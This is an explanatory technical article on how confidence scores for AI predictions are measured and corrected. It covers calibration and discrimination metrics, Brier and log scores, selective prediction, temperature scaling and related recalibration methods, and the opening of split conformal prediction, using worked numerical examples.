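# Confidence scores for individual AI predictions: how they are produced, how well they predict errors, and whether several help users more than one

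## What a confidence score claims and how it is tested

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates the chance that a single output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is correct. For example, an image classifier may label a chest scan "pneumonia" with a score of 0.9, or a language model may answer a question and report 80% confidence. People use these scores to separate outputs they can act on from those they need to check. According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector's confidence is low, and an automated diagnosis made with low confidence should go to a doctor.

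Many of the methods for testing confidence scores come from weather forecasting. The Brier score dates from 1950, and *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces the reliability diagram to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. Many machine-learning researchers took up the subject after Guo and colleagues reported that the neural networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but gave less trustworthy probabilities. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 measures and estimates that about ten new ones have been proposed each year since the paper by Guo and colleagues. Researchers mostly use a handful of them.

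Some systems attach several uncertainty signals to a result instead of a single score. Whether the extra signals help a machine catch its errors is a separate question from whether they help a person make better decisions. Answering either question requires a clear idea of what makes a single score good.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system has produced 1,000 outputs and experts have checked them all. The system gave 800 outputs a score of 0.9, and 640 of those were right. It gave the remaining 200 a score of 0.6, and 120 of those were right. Its overall accuracy is 76%.

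Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

P(output is correct | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

In the example, the outputs scored 0.6 meet this condition, since 120 of 200 is 60%. The outputs scored 0.9 do not, because only 80% of them are right, so the system is overconfident by ten percentage points at that score. The condition applies to groups of outputs because a single output is either right or wrong, and as Lane points out, only a score of exactly 0 or 1 could match it. The 160 wrong outputs among the 800 scored 0.9 are therefore very strong evidence of a fault, although one wrong output would be no evidence by itself.

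A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with the score on the horizontal axis and the accuracy of the outputs that received it on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system lies on the diagonal. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one below it, at (0.9, 0.8). Real systems rarely give many outputs exactly the same score, so analysts sort the scores into bins, commonly ten or fifteen, and plot each bin's accuracy against its mean score. The standard diagram does not show how many outputs each bin holds, so a reader could not tell that the point at (0.9, 0.8) represents four fifths of the cases in the example.

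The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of outputs:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |aₖ − mₖ|

Here N is the number of outputs, nₖ is the number in bin k, and aₖ and mₖ are the accuracy and mean score in that bin. The example gives 0.8 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.2 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.08.

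A classifier with many possible labels gives each one a probability, but ECE usually measures calibration only for the most probable label. Lane distinguishes two stricter standards, which require the probabilities to be calibrated for each label separately or for the whole list at once. These standards matter when a decision depends on a less likely label, such as a dangerous disease that the classifier ranks second.

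Discrimination is a different property: how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of correct outputs above a threshold against the share of wrong outputs above it, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

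AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · P(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of a correct output and S⁻ that of a wrong one. The example has 760 correct and 240 wrong outputs, which form 182,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong output. The correct output has the higher score in 640 × 80 = 51,200 pairs, and the scores tie in 112,000. Counting each tie as half gives (51,200 + 56,000) / 182,400, or about 0.59. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, so these scores rank the outputs poorly.

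A score can have either property without the other. If the system gave every output 0.76, its overall accuracy, the ECE would be 0, but every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be 0.5. If it instead gave all 760 correct outputs 0.52 and all 240 wrong ones 0.48, the AUROC would be 1, because a threshold of 0.5 separates every wrong output from every correct one. The ECE would be 0.48, however, because the scores would be far from the actual probabilities of being correct.

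In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. A score that reflected only a question's difficulty, and was therefore identical for right and wrong answers to it, reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A good AUROC on a mixed pool of questions can thus come entirely from telling easy questions from hard ones, so it does not establish that the score can separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

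### Scoring rules that reward both

The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the mean squared difference between the score sᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Each correct output scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and each wrong one adds 0.81. At a score of 0.6, a correct output adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum over the 1,000 outputs is 184, so the Brier score is 0.184. The constant score of 0.76 has a slightly better Brier score, 0.182, although it carries no information about which outputs are wrong.

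The reason becomes visible when one splits the Brier score into three parts. With ā for the overall accuracy and sₖ for the score that group k receives,

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(sₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first term is the calibration part, which statisticians call reliability, even though lower values are better. It measures how far the scores are from the accuracy of their groups, which in the example gives 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008. The discrimination part, or resolution, measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall 76%, and it lowers the total. Here it is 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.0064. The last term, 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824, depends only on how often the system is right. Overconfidence in the original scores adds 0.008 to the Brier score, while separating better outputs from worse ones subtracts only 0.0064, so the constant score does better. If the system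 reports 0.8 wherever it used to report 0.9, the calibration term drops to zero, the discrimination term stays the same, and the Brier score falls to 0.176.

| Scores | ECE | AUROC | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.008 | 0.0064 | 0.184 | 0.570 |
| Constant: 0.76 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.551 |
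| Corrected: 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.176 | 0.535 |

Changing 0.9 to 0.8 is a simple example of how methods such as temperature scaling adjust a classifier's scores after training. This change corrects the calibration but leaves the ranking just as poor.

Resolution and AUROC both concern discrimination, but resolution depends only on how the scores divide the outputs into groups, while AUROC also depends on which group gets the higher score. If the system swapped its two scores, giving 0.6 to the better group and 0.9 to the worse one, the resolution would still be 0.0064, but the AUROC would drop to about 0.41. The swap would affect the calibration part instead. Lane warns that the three-way split loses its meaning when every output has its own score, as is common with algorithms, because each group then contains only one output. Analysts have to bin the scores first, which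 introduces the problems of binning.

The Brier score belongs to the family of proper scoring rules. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by issuing the forecast that they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true chance of being correct is p and the system reports s, the expected penalty is

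p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the reported score s, and the remainder is smallest at s = p. The expected absolute difference |s − y| is generally not smallest there. For outputs with an 80% chance of being right, reporting 0.8 gives an expected absolute error of 0.32, while reporting 1.0 gives only 0.2, so a system trained to minimize this error would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

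ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because giving every output the same confidence score, equal to the overall accuracy, brings it to zero. Under a strictly proper rule, correctly using any real information about which outputs are more likely to be right gives a better expected score than that constant. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that the split into calibration and resolution exists for every proper score, not only the Brier score.

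The other widely used member of the family is the log score, also known as negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, on which developers train most classifiers:

Log score = −(1/N) · Σᵢ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

The log score ranks the three sets of scores in the table in the same order as the Brier score, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily. A wrong output scored 0.99 gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, which can never exceed 1 for a single output, and 4.6 under the log score, which has no upper limit. A wrong output with a score of exactly 1 makes the log score infinite. Lane considers this a fair penalty for calling a possible event impossible, but also a weakness when some labels are wrong, because a few bad labels can dominate the result.

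### Answering only when the score is high

In selective prediction, a system answers only when the score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. Two quantities describe the outcome. Coverage is here the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

Coverage = answered / all cases  
Selective risk = wrong answers / answered

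In conformal prediction, "coverage" instead means the share of cases in which a set of possible answers contains the true one.

With no threshold, the example system has a coverage of 1 and a risk of 0.24. With a threshold of 0.7, it answers 800 cases, 160 of them wrongly, so its coverage is 0.8 and its risk is 0.20. Declining a fifth of the cases lowers the risk by four percentage points. A perfect ranking at the same coverage would leave 40 wrong answers among the 800, a risk of 0.05.

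The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every coverage that some threshold can produce. If a score takes only two values, the curve has only two points, and how to connect them is a technical issue. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises a published implementation that treated outputs with equal scores as if they had an order, which adds noise to the curve wherever many outputs share a score.

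Researchers often report the area under this curve to compare methods without fixing a threshold. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the area gives too much weight to errors at the top of the ranking. An error in first place makes the risk 100% when the system answers one case, 50% when it answers two, and so on. Among 1,000 outputs, such an error adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error in the middle. Their alternative divides the number of wrong answers by all cases instead of by answered cases, which reduces the factor to two. It changed the ranking of methods on five of the six datasets they tested. They also find AUROC insufficient on its own for comparing methods, because it doesn't reflect how many errors the system makes.

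The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores, so correcting 0.9 to 0.8 does not change it. Calibration still matters for selective prediction because somebody has to choose the threshold, and the natural choice follows from the penalty for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule under which a correct answer gains 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ and an abstention gains nothing. Answering therefore has a positive expected value only when the chance of being correct exceeds τ. With τ at 0.85, the original system answers the 800 cases scored 0.9, gains 0.15 on each of the 640 it gets right and loses 0.85 on each of the 160 it gets wrong, for a total of −40 points. The corrected system ranks the cases identically but has no score above 0.85, so it abstains throughout and ends at zero. The original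 system's loss is therefore due entirely to its overconfident scores.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for a subgroup

Because calibration is measured over groups of outputs, the result depends on which groups one examines. Suppose that half of the 800 outputs the corrected system now scores at 0.8 answer questions in English and half in Swahili, and that the system is right in 380 of the 400 English cases and 260 of the 400 Swahili cases. The total is still 640, so the ECE is still 0 and the point in the reliability diagram still lies on the diagonal. But the right score would be 0.95 for the English answers and 0.65 for the Swahili ones, so 0.8 is 15 percentage points too low for English speakers and 15 too high for Swahili speakers.

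None of the overall measures of calibration reveals this, but Lane describes a variant of the reliability diagram that does. The analyst splits each bin into two groups of inputs, chosen so that their accuracies differ as much as possible, and plots both. The analyst needs the inputs or some description of them, which an outside evaluator may lack, and there are far more possible subgroups than anyone can test.

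A system that took the language into account and reported 0.95, 0.65 and 0.6 would have a Brier score of 0.158 instead of 0.176 and an AUROC of about 0.72 instead of 0.59. Its ECE would still be 0. Its scores would be better calibrated for users of each language, but the overall figures would show only better discrimination. The example also illustrates Terven and colleagues' caution that a lower Brier score does not by itself show improved calibration.

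### Defects of ECE and proposed remedies

ECE remains the most common measure of calibration, but it does not measure discrimination, and its value also depends on the choice of bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors can cancel within a bin. A small change to the example shows this. Suppose the better group, with 80% accuracy, receives a score of 0.77 and the worse one, with 60%, receives 0.72. With ten bins of equal width, both groups fall between 0.7 and 0.8, where the mean score and the accuracy are both 0.76, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.048, even though the outputs and scores are the same.

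ECE also depends on sample size, because it adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations accumulate instead of cancelling. If a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, the observed accuracy will typically miss 80% by about one percentage point in a bin with 800 outputs, and by about seven in a bin with 20. A perfectly calibrated system tested on few examples therefore appears miscalibrated, and more so with more bins. Lane points out that the same model's ECE falls as the test set grows, which makes figures from datasets of different sizes hard to compare. He adds that errors in small probabilities barely affect ECE. A score of 0.001 for something that happens 1% of the time is wrong by a factor of ten but adds at most 0.009.

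Bins with equal numbers of outputs give less biased estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width, but they become very wide where scores are sparse. Other methods correct the estimate for its expected bias or replace the bins with a smooth curve. For small samples, Lane repeats a recommendation to also report the square root of the Brier score, which can never be lower than the calibration error. This bound is loose, however. In the worked example it is 0.43, while the ECE is 0.08.

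No remedy can work in all circumstances. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof of this for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. If the scores can take any value around 0.5, then for every method of estimation there are patterns of data on which its average answer misses the truth by about 0.125 or more, however large the sample. The difficulty is that hardly any two outputs share exactly the same score, so an estimate has to assume that outputs with nearly equal scores have nearly equal accuracy. Their own proposal, rankECE, makes the most of that assumption. One sorts the outputs by score, takes the difference between outcome and score for each, multiplies the differences of neighbours and averages the products:

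rankECE = (1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − sᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ₊₁)

If the system is calibrated, neighbouring differences are unrelated and their products average zero. If it is overconfident in some range, neighbouring differences there tend to have the same sign, so their products are positive on average. The method needs no bins. The estimate's expected value never exceeds the true squared error, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n unless the gap between score and accuracy varies sharply between nearby scores. Another estimator, *V-ECE* (2026), fits a corrected version of the scores and uses it to estimate the error. For absolute gaps, its estimate is unbiased as long as the correction moves each score in the right direction, even if it moves the score too far or not far enough.

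Small differences in ECE between two systems mean little unless the bins and sample sizes match. If a paper reports ECE without an AUROC or a Brier score, readers can't tell whether the confidence scores can pick out any errors at all.

### Sources of uncertainty and changes in the data

A score of 0.6 can have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the case, as when a scan is too blurred for anyone to read, and more such examples would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when the scan shows a disease that was rare in the training data, and more data or a better model could reduce it. A single confidence score combines the two. Statisticians call the last term of the Brier split "uncertainty", but it does not measure aleatoric uncertainty. In the example this term is 0.1824, and taking the language of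 the question into account lowered the Brier score to 0.158, so part of the 0.1824 was reducible.

Every test described so far also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its developers used to train or calibrate it. It can undo calibration even if the system does not change. Suppose the share of Swahili questions among the outputs scored 0.8 rises from a half to three quarters. The accuracy of those outputs falls from 80% to 72.5%, so a score that was exactly right on the test set is now 7.5 percentage points too high. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their correction methods assume the same distribution throughout. In a study by Terven and colleagues, a component learned from one set of factual questions which answers to release. On a second set, it did worse than a system that never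 answers.

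## Correcting a classifier's scores after training

For each possible label, the last layer of a classifier produces a raw number, the logit. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of label k, and the sum runs over all labels. Suppose an image classifier gives "cat" a logit of 4, "fox" 2 and "dog" 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier chooses "cat", and its confidence score is the top probability, 0.84. The formula makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it does not ensure that 84% of outputs with a score of 0.84 are correct.

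### Why training can leave the probabilities too high

With several labels, developers train the classifier to minimize the log score, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. If the image shows a cat, the penalty is −ln 0.84 = 0.17. Doubling all three logits leaves the choice unchanged but raises the top probability to 0.98 and cuts the penalty to 0.02. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) separates a set of logits into a direction, which determines the chosen label, and a magnitude. For training examples that the network already classifies correctly, a larger magnitude always lowers the penalty. The penalty would reach its minimum only at a probability of exactly 1, which finite logits cannot produce. As *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) points out, training therefore keeps pushing probabilities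 towards the extremes even after the network classifies every training example correctly. The network still misclassifies some new images, and it now produces large logits for those errors too.

Guo and colleagues observed this while training a 110-layer ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Late in training, the log score on test images got worse while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%. They also found that ECE rose with depth and width, and with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. ECE fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling past the strength that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not claim that these associations are causal.

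Even a small classifier can be overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that plain logistic regression is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model and the examples far outnumber the parameters. Its simulations include a case with 2,000 examples and 100 input variables.

Changing the loss can reduce the problem during training. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) trained one version of a simple linear classifier with the log score and another with focal loss, which produces smaller weight updates. Both versions gave each input the same label, but the one trained with the log score had much larger weights and logits. Changing the loss requires retraining the classifier, whereas the correction methods below leave it unchanged.

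### The 2017 measurements and newer architectures

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were generally well calibrated on two-label tasks. Guo and colleagues later tested 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering photographs, house numbers, news articles and film reviews. Most had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer ResNet was right 72% of the time and had an ECE of 0.165. LeNet-5, a five-layer network designed in 1998, was right only 55% of the time but had an ECE of 0.049. A third network, a Wide ResNet, had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. Its ECE of 0.15 equaled the difference between those figures, so it was overconfident in practically every bin.

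These results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as accuracy improved. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no such general trend. Among the most accurate and best calibrated were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixers. Neither uses convolutions. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data hardly affected calibration. After temperature scaling, one network had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture plays a large part, although they did not isolate its effect.

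*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). This pattern did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where the convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. The paper did not test what causes the underconfidence, but it lists architecture, pretraining and regularization as candidates. Whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident therefore has to be measured for each classifier and task.

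### Three ways to map old scores to new ones

All the standard corrections use a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. The analyst runs the finished classifier on these examples, compares its scores with the true labels, and fits a function that turns old scores into new ones. The 1,000 outputs from the earlier example can serve as the calibration set for a two-label classifier. Of the 800 outputs scored 0.9, 80% are right, and of the 200 scored 0.6, 60% are right.

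**Platt scaling**, which John Platt published in 1999 for an older type of classifier, fits a slope a and an offset b:

q = σ(a·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The analyst chooses the values of a and b that give the best log score on the calibration set. The method normally predicts one of two labels, but it can predict whether an output is correct in the same way. The input z is then the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 2.20 for a score of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6. The best fit is a = 0.55 and b = 0.18, which changes 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. To limit overfitting, Platt also recommended training targets slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. With 98 positive examples, for instance, the target for each is 0.99.

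**Histogram binning** sorts the scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of that bin's calibration examples that were positive, which here means correct. This share minimizes the squared error within the bin. In the example, the bin around 0.9 gets 0.8 and the bin around 0.6 stays at 0.6. The method doesn't assume that the scores are off in any particular pattern, but it gives every output in a bin the same score, so any ranking among them is lost.

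**Isotonic regression** also minimizes squared error and produces a step function, but it finds the steps from the data and never gives a higher old score a lower new one. Suppose six calibration outputs, in order of rising score, are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right and right. With wrong counted as 0 and right as 1, the third and fourth break the rising order, so the method pools them and assigns both their average. The new scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are a weakness of the method, because a later error with a score of 1 makes the log score infinite.

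With more than two labels, analysts often fit one such function per label, treating all other labels as "not this one", and then rescale the results to add up to 1. This can change which label scores highest. Each function may also have few examples of its own label. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-100, or about 50 per label. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) adapts isotonic regression to account for the rescaling during fitting.

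### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 the logits 4, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.84, as before. At T = 2 they become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. As T grows, all labels approach equal probability, while a T below 1 makes the classifier more confident. The same method can therefore correct underconfidence, as it did for ConvNeXt in the study by Hekler and colleagues, where ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.016.

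The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest log score on the calibration set. Suppose the classifier produced the logits 4, 2 and 1 for each of 100 calibration images, and the true label had logit 4 in 63 cases, logit 2 in 23 and logit 1 in 14. The log score is 1.05 at T = 1 and 0.90 at T = 2. Guo and colleagues show that, at the best T, the average logit of the true labels equals the average logit expected under the classifier's probabilities. The true labels here average 0.63 × 4 + 0.23 × 2 + 0.14 × 1 = 3.12. The expected average is 3.65 at T = 1 and 3.12 at T = 2, so the best T is 2. The log score has a single minimum, which a computer finds in a fraction of a second.

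Temperature never changes the chosen label. The ratio of any two probabilities is

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T)

which exceeds 1 exactly when zᵢ is greater than zⱼ, whatever the positive value of T. The accuracy therefore stays the same.

With two labels, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of outputs by confidence, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve do not change. The top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a larger gap gives a higher probability at every temperature. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) adds that any improvement in the log score, measured over the whole population, must then come from better calibration. The paper also considers how to fit the temperature when the analyst learns only whether each score exceeds a chosen threshold.

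With three or more labels, the ranking can change. Compare the first image, with logits 4, 2 and 1, to another with logits 4, 2.5 and −4:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 4, 2.5, −4 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The first image has two moderately plausible alternatives, and a higher temperature raises the probability of both. The second has only one serious alternative. A system that answers only its most confident case would choose the first image at T = 1 and the second at T = 2. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower the AUROC of a classifier with many labels.

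Temperature scaling can be used on classifiers that have no logits, such as random forests, which count the votes of many decision trees, although *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) concludes that it cannot. The logarithms of a softmax classifier's probabilities differ from its logits only by a constant, which cancels in the formula, so one can divide the logarithms by T instead. The same calculation works for a forest's vote shares if one first replaces shares of exactly zero with a tiny positive number.

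### Which correction works best

In the two-label example, temperature scaling does worst. Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression all give the correct scores, 0.8 and 0.6. The best single temperature, about 1.57, lowers 0.9 to 0.80 but also lowers 0.6, which was already correct, to 0.56.

On real classifiers, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best on nearly all the image tasks and about as well as the other methods on text. The table shows five of their results. The last two columns give the share of wrong labels, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged.

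| Network and dataset | ECE before | ECE, histogram binning | ECE, isotonic regression | ECE, temperature scaling | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels, histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 27.8% | 34.8% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 44.9% | 54.1% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 22.6% | 48.3% |
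| Averaging network, news articles | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 20.1% | 25.1% |
| TreeLSTM, film reviews (two labels) | 0.066 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 11.8% | 12.1% |

In the ImageNet row, histogram binning improved the ECE but more than doubled the number of wrong labels. A comparison based on ECE alone would not have shown this increase in errors.

Much of temperature scaling's advantage comes from needing little data. Suppose a two-label classifier's confidence scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the analyst has 500 calibration examples. With ten bins, each holds 50 examples, and the measured accuracy of a bin whose true accuracy is 80% will typically be off by almost six percentage points. A temperature fitted to all 500 examples puts a score that should be 0.8 within about two points of that value. Platt scaling fits two numbers and needs only slightly more data. Isotonic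 regression usually needs considerably more because it estimates the whole shape of the curve. Guo and colleagues used calibration sets ranging from 872 film reviews to 25,000 photographs.

More flexible methods can also make calibration and accuracy worse. Vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier and offset, so it fits 200 numbers for 100 labels. Matrix scaling also lets every logit affect every label, which raises the count to 10,100. With 5,000 calibration images, matrix scaling raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.255 and its error rate from 28% to 39%. Vector scaling found nearly the same multiplier for every label, which led Guo and colleagues to conclude that network miscalibration is a simple fault best corrected by simple methods.

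*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) qualifies that conclusion. Its method first applies a temperature and then fits a matrix, with penalties that keep the result close to temperature scaling unless the data clearly support something more complex. The penalties weaken as the calibration set grows. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, covering 65 datasets, seven models and three ways of splitting the data, the method lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.0046, compared with 0.0024 for temperature scaling. Matrix scaling without penalties raised it by 0.0018. The gain is consistent but small in absolute terms. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, the method improved the log score by 0.608, compared with 0.602 for temperature scaling. For LeNet-5 the figures were 0.273 and 0.134, so some classifiers do benefit considerably. Berta and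 colleagues also found that the original published code for temperature scaling often failed to find the best T and made the average Brier score worse. Its developers have since fixed it, but earlier comparisons that used it may have underrated temperature scaling.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran a larger benchmark, *CalArena*, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. They judged each method by how much it changed the Brier score. They point out that a correction that sees only the classifier's probabilities cannot add information about the true label, so any improvement must come from calibration, while a loss of discrimination counts against the method. With two labels, the three best methods were Platt scaling on the logits and two close variants that bend its straight line slightly. With more labels, structured matrix scaling came first overall. Binning methods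 ranked well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. Ordinary isotonic regression did worse than a version that joins its steps with sloping lines.

How much correction helps depends on the classifier. Leaving the scores alone beat about half of the corrections for older types of model on tabular data with two labels, but fewer than a fifth for image networks. The benchmark did not include language models. The same four researchers built it and devised structured matrix scaling, so the method's first place still needs independent confirmation. Hekler and colleagues, who ranked methods mainly by ECE, found a version of isotonic regression better than temperature scaling on ImageNet but less reliable on medical images. Temperature scaling remains a sensible first choice for a neural network with a small calibration set, and a penalized matrix is worth testing when the labels behave differently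 from one another and there is enough data.

### What one fitted number cannot repair

Temperature scaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it cannot correct a bias towards one label. If a classifier gives "pneumonia" and "healthy" equal logits, both have a probability of 0.5 at every temperature. If only 30% of such scans show pneumonia, the analyst needs an offset like the b in Platt scaling. When a classifier is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs, the best single temperature may be wrong for both. Vector scaling can adjust each label separately.

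The right correction may be a curve rather than a straight line. Berta and colleagues analyse logistic regression on two classes whose data follow bell curves with different spreads. Even in this simple case, the ideal correction includes the square of the log-odds, which neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can reproduce.

Differences between subgroups are harder to correct. In the earlier example, 95% of the English answers scored 0.9 were right, but only 65% of the Swahili ones were. A method that uses only the score has to give both groups the same new score, and even the best choice, 0.8, is too low for the English answers and too high for the Swahili ones. More calibration data would not help, because the score does not indicate which language an answer is in.

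### Temperatures that depend on the input

Several variants replace the fixed T with a function T(x) of the input x. The chosen label still cannot change, because all the logits for a given input are divided by the same positive number. In the language example, the analyst could fit one temperature per language. A temperature of 0.75 turns the English 0.9 into 0.95, and 3.5 turns the Swahili 0.9 into 0.65. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) develops temperature scaling for data from several domains, such as different languages.

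When nobody has defined the groups in advance, the temperature can depend on the logits themselves. SMART, a method from *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), sets the temperature from the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, so it can correct near-ties and clear decisions by different amounts. In the two-label example, it could lower 0.9 to 0.8 and leave 0.6 unchanged, which a single temperature could not do. But it could not correct English and Swahili answers differently, because their margins are the same and telling them apart requires information about the input beyond its logits.

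SMART also fits its temperatures to a smoothed version of ECE instead of the log score, on the grounds that ECE directly measures the gap that recalibration is meant to close, but ECE does not reward discrimination. This matters more when the temperature varies, because dividing the logits of different inputs by different numbers can change the ranking of outputs even with two labels. The change can be an improvement, as with the two language temperatures, which raise the AUROC in the example. However, each of those temperatures is fitted to only 400 calibration examples instead of 800, and a function that responds to many features of the input can fit chance patterns in the calibration set, as unpenalized matrix scaling does.

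## Conformal prediction and sets of possible answers

Even after correction, a confidence score is an estimate that may be wrong. Conformal prediction offers a limited guarantee. It outputs a set of possible answers rather than one answer with a score, and the analyst chooses in advance how often the set may miss the true answer. With an error rate of 10%, the sets contain the true answer in at least 90% of cases on average. The share of sets that contain the true answer is called coverage.

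Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method requires no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the distribution of the data. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. It leaves the classifier unchanged and needs only a calibration set.

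### The split conformal algorithm

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger when the label y fits the input x less well. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration cases.
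3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the chosen error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

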